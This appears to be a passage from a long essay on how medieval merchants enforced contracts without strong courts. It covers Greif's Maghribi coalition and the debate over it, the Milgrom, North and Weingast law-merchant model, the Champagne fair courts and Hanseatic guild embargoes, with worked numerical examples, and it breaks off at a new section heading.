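Ellison also showed that very patient traders don't need the signal. They can divide the rounds into, for example, ten series, each containing every tenth round, and punish cheating only in the series where it occurred. This has the same effect as making the traders less patient.

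If each trader occasionally cheats by accident, the version with a public signal still keeps nearly all deals honest. Without the signal, honest dealing eventually breaks down, though patient traders lose little if accidents are rare enough. Traders who always cheat are a harder problem, because a trader who believes that many of his partners are like this has little reason to be honest after an amnesty. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement*, which models these disturbances, concludes that community enforcement suits low-stakes dealings.

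Contagion has another difficulty when punishing brings no immediate gain. A buyer who has met one dishonest seller gains nothing by distrusting the next one, who is almost certainly honest. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) showed how to overcome this in large communities of patient traders. All the sellers deal honestly for a long opening period, give bad service for a planned period, and then return to honesty permanently. A buyer who is cheated early on keeps trusting sellers until the planned bad period, when distrust is in her interest. The construction proves that cooperation is possible, but merchants seem unlikely to arrive at it by custom.

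### Merchants and their agents

Merchants usually know whom they are dealing with, and they gossip. The best-known example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. The economist Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that these traders kept their overseas agents honest through a "coalition" whose members shared news and refused to employ anyone who had cheated another member.

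A merchant in Fustat, in what is now Cairo, could avoid a dangerous voyage by shipping his goods to an agent in Sicily. The agent unloaded them, paid the customs duties and bribes, and chose the buyer and the price. He then held the merchant's money and could run off with it, or claim that the goods had sold for less than they did, which the merchant could not easily check. If merchants had expected this, they would not have sent the goods, and both merchants and agents would have been worse off.

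Cora joins in punishing Andy partly because she fears for her own standing. In Greif's account, by contrast, nobody punishes a merchant for hiring a known cheat. Merchants avoid known cheats because keeping a cheat honest takes a higher wage. Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, restates the model Greif published in 1993, and a simplified version shows why the wages differ.

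Suppose an agent can make off with X, after which no merchant will ever hire him, and that agents without work earn nothing. A wage W keeps him honest if the job is worth at least X to him. In each round there is a chance s that the merchant has to let him go for reasons unrelated to his conduct, such as bankruptcy. An unemployed agent who has never cheated finds new work with probability h in each round. Unemployment is therefore worth a fraction H = h/(1 − δ(1 − h)) of what a job is worth. The lowest wage that keeps the agent honest is

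W = X[1 − δ(1 − s) − δsH].

Let X be 10, δ 0.9, s 0.2 and h 0.5. An agent with a clean record stays honest for a wage of about 1.2. A known cheat can't expect anyone else to hire him, so his H is 0 and he needs a wage of 2.8 to stay honest. A merchant will therefore prefer the agent with the clean record, even if he thinks both men are equally honest by nature. The difference in wages depends on s, the chance of losing the job through no fault of one's own. If s were 0, neither man would expect to need another job, and both would stay honest for a wage of 1.

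The boycott depends on what merchants expect of one another. Each merchant expects the others to shun an agent who has cheated, so he believes that the agent has little left to lose and that it is prudent to shun him too. If merchants expected others to hire the cheat as readily as anyone else, he would cost no more to employ than an honest agent, and nobody would have a reason to shun him. Greif thinks that the Genoese merchants of the twelfth century did not expect a collective boycott, and relied instead on courts and on each merchant's own threat to dismiss his agent.

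The same reasoning explains why members mostly hired members. An outsider did not expect other members to hire him later, so he had less to lose by cheating. An agent who was also a merchant had more to lose, because other members held his goods and money and could refuse to pay him. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) reports that 71% of the Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly in its data worked both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21% in mid-twelfth-century Genoa.

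Harbord found a gap in the model. If only the merchant sees his agent cheat, and finding a replacement costs something, the merchant has no reason to dismiss the agent. Agents foresee this, so they all cheat. Harbord closed the gap using Greif's own report that the Maghribis shunned a cheat only until he compensated his victim. The compensation must be at least what the agent gained by cheating, but less than he would lose by never working again.

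Compensation gives merchants a motive to make false accusations. Harbord suggests that another Maghribi custom limited these accusations, since any trader was free to cheat a merchant accused of cheating. Compensation also works better than permanent boycotts when merchants sometimes accuse the wrong man, because trade under permanent boycotts collapses once enough agents have bad reputations.

### Letters from a synagogue

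Almost everything known about these traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a store of discarded papers in a synagogue in Fustat. The congregation kept these papers because they might contain the name of God. Nobody deposited them systematically, and no trader's correspondence is complete. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about known traders, most of them letters between merchants and agents.

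According to a content analysis by the historian Jessica Goldberg, which Greif cites, about 15% of the text in the letters is devoted to how other traders behaved, more than is devoted to any other subject except reports of transactions. By contrast, thousands of letters survive from one sixteenth-century Genoese family, and none gives outsiders the details of a deal.

Some letters appear to describe a boycott. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained to a former associate that the man was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote in another letter that nobody in those lands would go into business with him. In another case, a trader in Palermo sold an associate's pepper at a low price and later sold his own for more. He shared the gain, although he had no legal duty to do so and was planning to do less business with the associate.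 Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation among the other traders.

### The dispute over the coalition

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected this whole account. They argued that the Maghribis enforced contracts through the courts and did business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed.

The dispute over the examples depends largely on how individual letters are read. Edwards and Ogilvie hold that Abūn's accusers spoke in a court of law, so any damage to his reputation only added to a legal sanction. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, means a place where people gather, and that nothing else in the letter points to a trial. His reading seems stronger, and Goldberg also thinks that Abūn lost most of his associates because of the accusation. But Greif had originally written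 that merchants as far away as Sicily dropped Abūn, while Edwards and Ogilvie find evidence of a reaction no more than 315 miles away. Greif answers that Abūn's correspondent had relatives in Sicily and must have told them, which is plausible but is an inference.

The case of Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, an agent in Tunisia, is harder to assign to either side. Around 1040 a merchant in Fustat accused him of failing to hand over the proceeds of a sale. Yaḥyā wrote that people had turned hostile and that those who owed him money were withholding it. Edwards and Ogilvie say that the trouble began when a power of attorney arrived, and that the unpaid debts belonged to his father's estate. Greif answers that Yaḥyā was liable for his father's debts anyway, and that the merchant had already appealed to the court several times without result. The merchant then threatened, in an appeal to a court, to tell Jewish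 communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done, so he evidently thought that both the court and publicity were worth trying.

Whether the traders worked with outsiders is easier to settle with numbers. Greif counted the Muslim agents and partners in all the references that Edwards and Ogilvie gave and found between six and ten, less than 2% of the at least 550 associates in the documents they drew on. In Genoa, outsiders sent or carried at least 18% of the value that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. Greif points out that the traders' papers, though kept in a synagogue, include legal documents that record many business ties between Jews and Muslims, just not in long-distance trade. The few Muslim associates he found do not refute his model, because it predicts few outside agents rather than none.

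The sharpest disagreement is about courts. Greif (2008), in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, found 29 court documents among the 745 documents in the larger of Gil's two collections.

| Subject of the court document | Number |
|---|---|
| Estates of dead traders | 13 |
| Other private matters | 4 |
| Partnership and debt contracts | 6 |
| Disputes between merchants and agents | 3 |
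| Deeds that may have ended such disputes | 3 |

At most six of the 745 documents (0.8%) are therefore court records of disputes with agents. The law required estates to go through a court, so estate records do not show that traders chose to rely on judges. Greif adds that estate cases outnumber agency disputes by at least two to one, even though a merchant hired agents many times and could die abroad only once.

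He also read every tenth document in both collections, 83 in all. In 2008 he reported one legal dispute over agency among the Maghribis, and in 2012 two, having added the appeal against Yaḥyā. With so few cases, classifying one document differently can double the count, but the count is small either way.

Edwards and Ogilvie object that the Geniza was meant for papers in Hebrew script, so the records of Muslim courts, written in Arabic script, would not have ended up there. Greif replies that the Geniza holds many Arabic documents, that legal records are its largest group of historical documents, and that Jews still took most civil cases to Jewish courts. These are good reasons to doubt that the records of hundreds of lawsuits have been lost.

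Rare lawsuits do not prove that courts were unimportant, because a court that everyone feared would also hear few cases. Greif grants this, so he also looks at what the courts could do. The Jewish court could not check an agent's report for itself, and it awarded no damages or interest for late payment. Commercial cases could take years or even generations. One merchant's former partner avoided him for about ten years, and the merchant pursued him only after hearing that he was in Fustat. About three-quarters of agency relations were "formal friendships", in which traders served as each other's unpaid agents and had the least legal protection. Merchants who counted on the courts would probably have chosen another arrangement.

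The traders lived under governments that could use force, whether or not the traders asked for their help. When the authorities in Fustat suspected one trader's brother of helping a debtor escape, they seized the trader's goods and tortured his son and another relative, both of whom died. So even if Greif is entirely right, the Maghribis show only that merchants could enforce bargains among themselves without much help from courts, not that groups can keep the peace without a ruler.

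The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. According to Greif's *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Edwards and Ogilvie first called the legal system the Maghribis' main way of enforcing contracts, then in 2009 described it as working alongside reputation. By 2012, in his account, they held that the surviving evidence was too thin to show how important the courts were, and that traders turned to them as a last resort. Greif is an opponent in the debate, but the published abstracts support the general direction of his summary. In the 2012 version, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts informally.

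Greif accepts that the Maghribis used courts to register agreements, settle debts and publicize misconduct, and says he never denied it. He also says he never claimed that they formed an exclusive group that jointly decided to shun outsiders, and he thinks his main argument would hold even if the relevant community consisted of all Arabic-speaking Jewish traders.

Greif and his critics Edwards and Ogilvie still disagree about whether a network with no clear membership can do what Greif's coalition did. In his model, an agent stays honest because he expects future work from other members. This works without a list of members, provided that enough merchants hear of the cheating and the cheat cannot simply find work elsewhere. Edwards and Ogilvie also maintain that European merchants combined reputation and law in much the same way, and they find no evidence that the Maghribis held more collectivist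 beliefs. Greif insists that the Maghribis did differ from the Genoese and that the difference had cultural origins. Economists still use the example, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* lists the Maghribis among the prominent cases of cooperation.

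## Judges who keep records but cannot compel

Merchants who write to each other can spread news of a cheat, but a merchant at a large international fair may meet people from many countries and know nothing about any of them. Milgrom and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that strangers who never meet twice always cheat if they have no records. To make honesty worthwhile, they add a judge who hears disputes and keeps a list of unpaid judgments, but who cannot jail anyone or seize goods. They call him the law merchant, after the body of commercial law that merchants supposedly developed for themselves in medieval Europe.

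### How the judge works

Each round of trade has six steps.

1. Before they trade, each partner may pay a cost Q to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments. Both partners learn who asked and what the judge answered.
2. They trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. Either partner may appeal to the judge at a cost of C, but only if he made a query in step 1.
4. If the partner who appeals was honest and the other cheated, the judge awards him damages of J. Milgrom and colleagues assume that the judge always gets the facts right.
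5. The cheater may pay the damages or refuse. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least J, because assets can lose value when they change hands.
6. The judge adds any unpaid judgment to his permanent record.

Milgrom and colleagues propose a strategy for everyone to follow. A trader with a clean record always queries the judge before trading. If both partners have queried and both have clean records, they deal honestly. Otherwise both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade. A victim appeals, and a cheater pays the damages unless he already has another judgment outstanding.

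Theorem 3 gives the condition under which this is an equilibrium (strictly, a *sequential equilibrium*, the counterpart of subgame perfection for parties who do not know everything that has happened):

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

As before, α is the payoff from cheating an honest partner. The condition sets one upper limit and two lower limits on f(J), which is what the fine costs the cheater.

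There is a ceiling because the cheater must be willing to pay. Suppose Andy has cheated Earl and lost the case. If he pays, he can go on earning 1 − Q in every later round, the 1 he gets from honest dealing minus the cost of a query. If he refuses, every later partner will hear of it from the judge, and he will earn nothing. He therefore pays only if f(J) is no more than the present value of his future trade, which is (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

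The fine must also cost Andy at least α − 1, or he could cheat, pay it and still profit. It must cost him at least f(C) as well, which is equivalent to J being at least C. If the award is less than the appeal costs Earl, he will not appeal, and without appeals the judge has nothing to record.

Milgrom and colleagues give a table of values that satisfy the condition. Its first row fits the running game, where α is 2. A query and an appeal each cost 0.5, half of any payment is lost in transfer, and δ is about 2/3. Andy's future trade is then worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. His gain from cheating is also 1, and so is f(C), because a payment of 0.5 costs the payer 1. The fine must therefore cost him exactly 1.

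The table's last column gives the judgment as 1.0, but this satisfies the condition only if the figure is f(J), the cost to Andy. If the judge awarded Earl 1, Andy would have to give up 2 to pay it, which is more than his future trade is worth, so he would refuse. The award to Earl is therefore 0.5, just enough to repay him for appealing. In this example the fine deters Andy but does not compensate Earl for having been cheated.

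These conditions are only just met, so a small rise in costs would undo the system. If three-quarters of any payment were lost in the transfer instead of half, δ would have to be at least 0.8. Milgrom and colleagues expect such losses to be large when traders live far apart and mostly own things that are hard to hand over, such as land. Groups in different galaxies would be an extreme case. Free queries would lower the threshold in the original example from 2/3 to 1/2, the same as when everyone knows everyone's standing.

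### Why traders bother to ask

A trader who checks his partner's record helps deter others from cheating strangers, but checking costs him something, and only his current partner will ever know if he skips it. One would expect most traders to leave the checking to others.

The judge prevents this by hearing appeals only from traders who made a query. If Earl doesn't ask about Andy, Andy knows that Earl cannot appeal, so Andy cheats him. In the example, Earl would save 0.5 by skipping the query but lose the 1 he would have earned from an honest deal. The award similarly gives victims a reason to give evidence. Without it, Earl would gain nothing by warning Andy's future partners after being cheated. With it, he has a reason to complain, and his complaint puts Andy's conduct on record.

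If everyone follows the strategy, nobody cheats, appeals or pays a fine. Appeal costs and transfer losses therefore reduce nobody's income, although they must be low enough for the threat to be credible. Traders pay only to query their partners' records, which are always clean. In the example, these queries use up half the gains from trade. Milgrom and colleagues argue that any system based on boycotts requires some spending on information, and that theirs probably requires little because traders need to ask only one person one simple question. They concede that they cannot prove it is the cheapest possible arrangement.

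In *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, the legal scholar Nicholas Almendares (2025) sees the paper's main lesson as how little information traders need to keep each other honest. A blockchain such as Bitcoin's lets anyone look up every past transaction, which he considers far more than traders need. He also points out that a cheater who pays gets a clean slate. The Maghribis reportedly did much the same, ending a boycott once the cheat had compensated his victim.

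### A judge who takes bribes

Traders who rely on a judge's list of defaulters give the judge power over them. Milgrom and colleagues study this by letting the judge demand a bribe from a trader with a clean record and threaten to report him as a defaulter if he refuses. They assume the judge will carry out the threat, since otherwise the trader could ignore it.

In the equilibrium they describe, a trader who has never paid a bribe refuses and sits out the round. He loses one round's trade but keeps all the later ones. A trader who has paid before has shown the judge that he will pay, and the judge then demands everything he could make in each round from then on. Since such a trader has no future income to protect, he cheats his partner at once and ignores the fine. The most Andy can get by paying his first bribe is therefore α − Q, minus the bribe itself, so he refuses even a tiny one if

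(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ α − Q.

The judge then has no reason to make the threat, because a trader who stays away pays no fee. This works even if victims cannot warn each other, since each deals with the same judge repeatedly. But traders must be more patient than Theorem 3 requires. In the example, α − Q is 1.5, so δ must be at least 3/4 rather than 2/3. Traders with a δ between those values are patient enough to use an honest judge but would give in to extortion.

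Bribes to hide real judgments are harder to stop. Suppose Andy refuses to pay Earl and then offers the judge money to keep quiet about it. Andy can make 1.5 by cheating his next partner and share it with the judge, so both gain. Milgrom and colleagues think this is probably the hardest kind of corruption to prevent, and they do not solve it. If the judge published his list, Earl could see that Andy's name was missing, but then nobody would need to pay for queries, and the judge would need another source of income.

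### The courts of the Champagne fairs

Milgrom and colleagues based their model partly on the fairs of Champagne, the center of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Six fairs a year rotated among four towns and drew merchants from Flanders, France, Italy and Provence. A merchant could promise to deliver goods or pay later, then go home and break the promise. In their account, merchants dealt with such problems through their own law and judges, "without the benefit of state enforcement of contracts". The fairs did not require queries, but officials controlled who came in, so traders could assume that anyone they met there had settled any judgment against him. Milgrom and colleagues also mention that merchants caught cheating at a fair went to jail, which their model does not include.

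Historical evidence suggests that force was central to justice at the Champagne fairs. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) found no private judges there. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and at each fair one of their provosts judged cases in a temporary wooden lodge. The first record of these lodges dates from 1176, just before the fairs became internationally important. The counts also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1220s held a court throughout each fair. By the 1260s the wardens could fine merchants, confiscate their goods and lock them up.

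Merchants could also take their disputes to town courts and church courts. A priory in Provins had jurisdiction for the first week of the autumn fair, and its court was so popular that it usually sat until midnight on the last day. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that competition among the courts encouraged them to be impartial. These courts resembled the overlapping authorities that Ostrom admired in American cities, but they held their powers under the counts' charters.

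A debtor who had left Champagne was harder to reach. After about 1260, the wardens could write to the authorities where he was staying and ask them to make him pay. If they had written at least three times without result, they could threaten to ban all the merchants under that authority from the fairs. In a case of 1299–1300, they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine for a debt of 1,600 livres. The mayor decided that the man owed nothing, and the wardens threatened to ban the merchants of London, not those of Florence.

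These threats often failed. The London authorities stalled the wardens from 1293 to 1300, and officials in Florence once replied that they were too busy to deal with an unpaid debt. In 1264 merchants from Cahors came to the fairs despite a ban. But Edwards and Ogilvie reason that creditors would not have paid for such a laborious procedure if it never worked.

The fairs had by then prospered for about eighty years, and Edwards and Ogilvie find only two earlier mentions of bans, neither over an ordinary debt between merchants. They suggest that merchants paid because a defaulter could escape the courts only by staying away for good, and no other market offered the same profits. This closely resembles the ceiling in Theorem 3, under which a cheater pays if the debt is worth less than the trade he would lose. But the defaulter in the theorem loses his trade because other traders refuse to deal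 with him, whereas in Champagne he lost it because officials would arrest him if he came back. The fairs are therefore good evidence that the prospect of future trade can discipline people beyond a court's reach, but not that it can do so where no court has any force.

Two other scholars also give governments a large role. Sgard (2015), in *Global economic governance during the middle ages*, argues that merchants expected authorities across Europe to enforce the fairs' judgments, through a mixture of agreements and power struggles. He thinks threats of reprisal worked because of the French king's political weight and the fairs' hold on the market. The legal historian Emily Kadens doubts the wider story that merchants made their own law. Kadens (2004) argued that merchants' customs might have failed without police power behind them. Kadens (2015), in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, added that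 merchants had little need for a law of their own, partly because local governments protected their rights.

None of this refutes Theorem 3. Under the model's assumptions, a judge without force does keep strangers honest, and Milgrom and colleagues presented the model as a simplification not tied to any particular place or date. But anyone who wants to rely on such a judge can no longer cite Champagne as a place where one succeeded.

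The decline of the fairs also shows the danger of a judge who has force. The county passed to the French crown in 1285, and in January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. Some Flemish merchants could not pay their debts because the crown had taken their property, so the authorities banned them from the fairs. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9, and trade moved to cities such as Bruges. The corrupt judge in the model can ruin a trader's name, but a trader who defies him loses only one round's business, whereas the king could take everything a merchant had brought with him.

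### When courts displace reputation

If private judges did once govern trade, Milgrom and colleagues think state courts replaced them because states offered a cheaper service. When a court can seize a defaulter's property, traders do not need to check every partner, which saves each of them the cost of a query in every round.

*On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer 2014) models traders who differ in location, knowledge and other ways. News of cheating is less likely to reach people who are very different from the trader who reports it. A court can compel payment, but suing costs money, and the court sometimes fails to recognize a valid claim. The court keeps traders honest if the expected damages cover the victim's cost of suing and exceed what the cheater gained.

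These two requirements closely match the floors in Theorem 3, but there is no ceiling, because the cheater cannot refuse to pay. This matters most when the stakes are high. Suppose queries cost 0.5 and δ is 0.9, so a trader's future business is worth 4.5. A judge who only keeps records cannot deter a trader who would gain more than that by cheating once. A bigger fine would not help, because the cheater would rather give up his future business than pay it. Consistent with this, Masten and Prüfer find that reputation tends to work best for low-value deals and courts for high-value ones, since small claims are not worth suing over. A judge who only keeps records could not deter a value zone that would gain a whole galaxy by breaking one agreement, unless its future dealings with the others were worth even more.

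They also find that courts make boycotts less effective. If a court will hold Andy to his next contract, his next partner can safely deal with him even if she knows he has cheated before. Suppose δ is 0.6 and queries are free. Andy would then lose 1.5 if all his future partners refused to deal with him, which is enough to deter him from cheating for a gain of 1. If half of those partners can rely on a court, they will keep trading with him and he will lose only 0.75, so he will cheat in deals too small for the court. A partial sovereign could therefore leave some agreements less secure than they would be with none.

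Masten and Prüfer use the model to explain the history of European trade. In the early Middle Ages the largest merchant ships carried less than 75 tons. By 1600 some carried 500 tons in northern Europe and more than 1,000 in the Mediterranean. Cheaper transport made it profitable to deal in more kinds of goods with less familiar people, and courts suited such deals better than reputation did. Masten and Prüfer doubt that the growing power of states is the whole explanation, because large empires governed much of China and India for long periods while merchants there continued to rely on kin, guilds and castes.

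The comparison with Asia is a good reason to take Masten and Prüfer's theory seriously, but the European part assumes that merchants' courts came first and state courts took over later. Champagne does not fit this sequence, since the counts' courts were there from the start. Masten and Prüfer themselves found little documentary evidence that merchants obeyed the early commercial courts for fear of ostracism. They suggest that the threat may have worked so well that nobody needed to carry it out, but the records would look just as thin if there had been no threat.

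### Uses where the law cannot reach

Almendares finds the model useful where law is absent or too expensive to use, though he knows that scholars doubt whether the medieval code existed. His examples include international law and the US Congress, whose members cannot make a legally binding promise to pass a law next term. He adds that the system needs some central authority, which helps when people may disagree about what counts as cheating. Groups with different values would probably disagree about this often. For example, Earl and Andy might agree that Andy has built something but dispute whether it is hedonium.

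A central record is also difficult to maintain when people trade in many places. Milgrom and colleagues' model covers only one trading center, which they consider a weakness. They imagine a merchant who briefly visits a smaller fair, cheats someone there, and returns to Champagne with his right to trade intact. Value zones would face the same problem if each region kept its own list and did not share it. Milgrom and colleagues thought that other medieval institutions, including merchant guilds, had helped merchants with the problems of distance.

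## Merchant guilds and the collective embargo

Courts can hear disputes between merchants, but they are little help to a merchant robbed by the ruler who runs them. Medieval rulers invited foreign merchants into towns where the rulers could seize everything the merchants had brought. The merchants could seldom retaliate, because fortified towns were hard to attack. A weak value zone trading with a much stronger one would face the same danger.

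Rulers often wanted foreign merchants to be safe. In 1283 Edward I of England complained that poor protection was keeping them away, "to the detriment of merchants and of the whole kingdom". But merchants had little reason to trust a ruler's promise once their goods were within his reach. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued that merchant guilds solved this problem because they could threaten to withdraw all their members' trade if the ruler mistreated any of them. On this view, a powerful ruler gains by helping foreign merchants organize, because they can then believe his promises.

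### Why one merchant's boycott is too weak

Greif's later chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* sets out the model. In each round, x merchants visit a city, and their trade is worth f(x) in total. The city takes a share τ of this in tax and spends a share c on protecting the merchants. It can leave any of them unprotected, in which case it saves their part of the cost and they lose their goods. The saving can also represent what the city gains by robbing them itself. Total trade is highest at x*, the efficient number of merchants.

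Suppose x merchants do trade worth x(2,000 − x)/1,000 in each round. This peaks at 1,000 when there are 1,000 merchants, each trading goods worth 1. Let the tax be 10%, the cost of protection 5% and the discount factor δ 0.9. If the city leaves one merchant unprotected, it saves 0.05 and he never comes back. The other 999 merchants take over nearly all his business, and together they do trade worth 999.999. The city's loss over all later rounds is therefore worth only 0.00045 today, less than a hundredth of what it saved. The loss would be worth 0.45 if nobody took over his business.

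The general argument is short. If the city cheats a small fraction ε of the merchants, it saves εcf(x*) now. Those merchants stay away, so trade falls by about εx*f′(x*) in every later round, where f′ is the value that one more merchant adds. The present value of the city's loss is

ε(τ − c)x*f′(x*)δ/(1 − δ).

Trade is at its peak at x*, so f′(x*) and the loss are both zero. Separate boycotts therefore cannot keep the city honest at the efficient volume of trade, however patient the city is (Proposition 4.1).

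The problem remains even if the merchant's friends hear of the cheating and also stay away. If nine friends join the merchant in the example, the city's loss rises to 0.045, still less than the 0.05 it saved by cheating. In the full model each merchant is vanishingly small, so a boycott by any fixed number of them causes no loss. Greif adds that news travelled slowly and that merchants could honestly disagree about whether a ruler had broken an agreement.

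The result depends on how much the city saves by not protecting a merchant. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, point out that the city may save only the extra cost of adding one merchant to those it already protects. In the example, this saving is 0.00005, which is less than the city would lose from even a lone merchant's boycott. But they accept the original conclusion for a city that seizes goods, which is the case that matters most to a party facing a much stronger one.

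Proposition 4.1 also holds only if merchants are numerous and interchangeable. Losing any one trading partner would probably hurt a strong zone that had only three.

### Why merchants break embargoes

A guild can organize all its members to boycott a city that cheats any of them. If all 1,000 merchants stay away, the city loses its whole net income of 50 a round, which is worth 450 today. It could save at most 50 by leaving everyone unprotected. In general, a complete embargo deters the city if δ is at least c/τ, which is 1/2 in the example.

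Greif's Proposition 4.3 shows that this can be an equilibrium even if the guild does nothing except announce embargoes. During an embargo, each merchant stays at home because he expects the city to cheat him, and the city would cheat him because it expects the embargo to continue whatever it does. Greif finds these expectations implausible because a city that has lost trade should welcome a merchant who ignores the embargo. Farrell and Maskin had much the same reason for distrusting punishments that both sides would like to call off.

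In the example, the first merchant to return would have the market to himself and do trade worth almost 2, twice the usual amount. The city's future income from him would be worth about 0.9, while the city could save only 0.1 by failing to protect him. He can therefore trust the city without a guild's support, and so can the merchants who follow him, until about 940 have returned.

If the guild cannot stop the other 940 merchants from trading with the city, the city can cheat 60 merchants and save 3, while losing income worth only about 1.6, because the 940 still bring in 99.6% of the usual trade. Driving some merchants away makes each remaining merchant more valuable to the city and therefore safer, so those who remain have less reason to stand by the victims.

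Greif concludes that an effective guild must be able to punish its own members. Many guilds had exclusive trading rights in their home towns, and a member who ignored an embargo could lose his share of them, which gave him a reason to comply. Flemish regulations of 1240 barred a merchant who defied the guild from selling, lodging or eating with the others, and fined anyone who ignored the ban.

Genoa policed its merchants closely. In 1343, during a Genoese embargo on Tabriz in Persia, a merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China and went home by the shortest route, which passed through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to the city's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted Tommaso because illness had forced him to go that way and he had carried no merchandise.

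In this theory, merchants can restrain a foreign ruler without a higher sovereign, but they do so by giving their guild some of a sovereign's powers over its members.

### Embargoes of Sicily and Bruges

Around 1050, according to Greif, the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders a tariff of 10% instead of the 5% set by Islamic law. They responded by sending their goods to Tunisia, and after a year he dropped the extra charge. They apparently managed this without a formal guild, but it was an easy case because the ruler had raised the tariff on all Jewish traders, so each had his own reason to leave. In Greif's model, the ruler robs a few merchants and treats the rest well.

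The German merchants in Bruges are a better test. They belonged to what became the Hansa, an association of trading towns in northern Europe. Zoomer (2024) notes in *‘To his utter undoing in this world’* that the Hansa had no overarching ruler, since its towns were subject to different princes. In Bruges the Germans had a *Kontor*, a local office that any visiting German merchant could join. The Kontor could organize the merchants in Bruges but could not punish them in their home towns.

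In 1280, after repeated mistreatment, the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade from Bruges to Aardenburg. Two years later Bruges agreed to new terms. Greif reports that the city then respected the rights of the well-organized Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans. He thinks Bruges had learned that the Kontor could not control German merchants elsewhere who might want to trade during another embargo.

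After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, the German towns stopped exporting grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. A chronicler described a famine so great that the Norwegians had to make amends. When Bremen refused to join the embargo, the other towns excluded its merchants from every Kontor. Greif regards Bremen's exclusion as a milestone because the towns had shown that they could act together against one of their own.

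The Germans left Bruges again in 1307, this time without the other foreigners, and stayed away until 1309. Bruges kept the resulting agreement, and Flemish trade grew for the next fifty years. Greif attributes this success to the German towns' new ability to discipline merchants and one another. The larger Italian cities had not needed a league to enforce discipline, since each controlled its own merchants and did too much trade for a foreign port to ignore.

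A third embargo followed in 1358, after Bruges refused to compensate the Germans for losses suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. By then the towns had placed the Kontor under a common assembly, and they threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that disobeyed. Bruges tried to split them by offering privileges to Cologne, which refused, and to Kampen, a town outside the Hansa, which accepted. Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders* reports that grain became scarce in Bruges and that by the summer of 1360 the Flemings had accepted almost all the demands.

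These events happened in the order that Greif's theory predicts, but Bremen is weak evidence for it. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, observe that Bremen's merchants traded successfully outside the Hansa for 74 years before the town asked to return. They find no other case in which the Hansa expelled a town for refusing to join an embargo. When the Hansa boycotted Flanders in 1388, the Prussian towns did not take part, received special concessions and went on trading there, and the Hansa chose not to expel them. Prussian towns also refused to support a blockade of the Low Countries in 1438, and the blockade failed.

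The small number of expulsions does not show whether the threat of expulsion worked, because an effective threat seldom has to be carried out. Zoomer finds that Hanseatic merchants rarely took their quarrels with each other to outside courts, an offence for which the Kontor could expel them, and suggests that they valued their privileges too much to risk losing them. But the Prussian towns defied the Hansa openly and went unpunished. The threat seems to have deterred individual merchants somewhat, but had much less effect on towns that could do without the Hansa. Powerful zones in a league might be just as hard to discipline, and their absence would weaken an embargo most.

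### Damages instead of discipline

If the Hansa could not reliably punish its members, something else must explain why so many joined its embargoes. Von der Fehr and Harbord suggest that members joined because of the terms on which an embargo ended. Guilds usually demanded compensation for the victims and returned once the city had paid.

Suppose the city in the example cheats one merchant, and the guild announces that its members will return once he has received damages. The damages must be worth at least 0.05 today to remove the city's profit, and the city will pay this to recover trade worth 450. A merchant who breaks the embargo now has nothing to offer the city, because all 1,000 members will be back in the next round once it pays. Protecting him would cost the city 0.1 and gain it nothing, so it does better to cheat him. He expects this and stays at home, even though the guild has no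 power over him.

The argument still holds if 940 merchants break the embargo together. Dealing honestly with these merchants forever is worth about 498 to the city, while cheating them once, paying the damages and going back to the guild is worth about 550. Although most merchants never receive damages, the damages support the embargo because they make it cheap for the city to settle with the whole guild.

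This result depends on the assumptions that the guild does not avenge members whom the city cheats while they are breaking the embargo, and that no rival guild is ready to replace it. Von der Fehr and Harbord find that when rivals can form, a guild keeps its place only if it has exactly the number of members the city prefers.

Guilds asked for compensation and often got it. Bruges paid German merchants 11,100 Flemish pounds in 1392 for goods it had confiscated, and 8,000 in 1438 after the murder of Germans at Sluis. But payment did not always make a city trustworthy. Von der Fehr and Harbord list Tabriz among the guilds' successful demands because in 1344 its ruler promised to repay the Genoese and they lifted their embargo. Greif reports that the traders who then flocked to Persia were robbed and many were killed.

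The larger difficulty for this theory is how cities treated merchants who broke embargoes. Under the theory, the city would cheat them, but Bruges offered privileges to Kampen and Cologne in 1358 and gave the Prussian towns special terms after 1388. This looks much more like the embargo-breaking that worried Greif. Demands for compensation probably made embargoes shorter and easier to end, but there is little evidence that they made trading with a boycotted city dangerous.

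### Guilds as cartels

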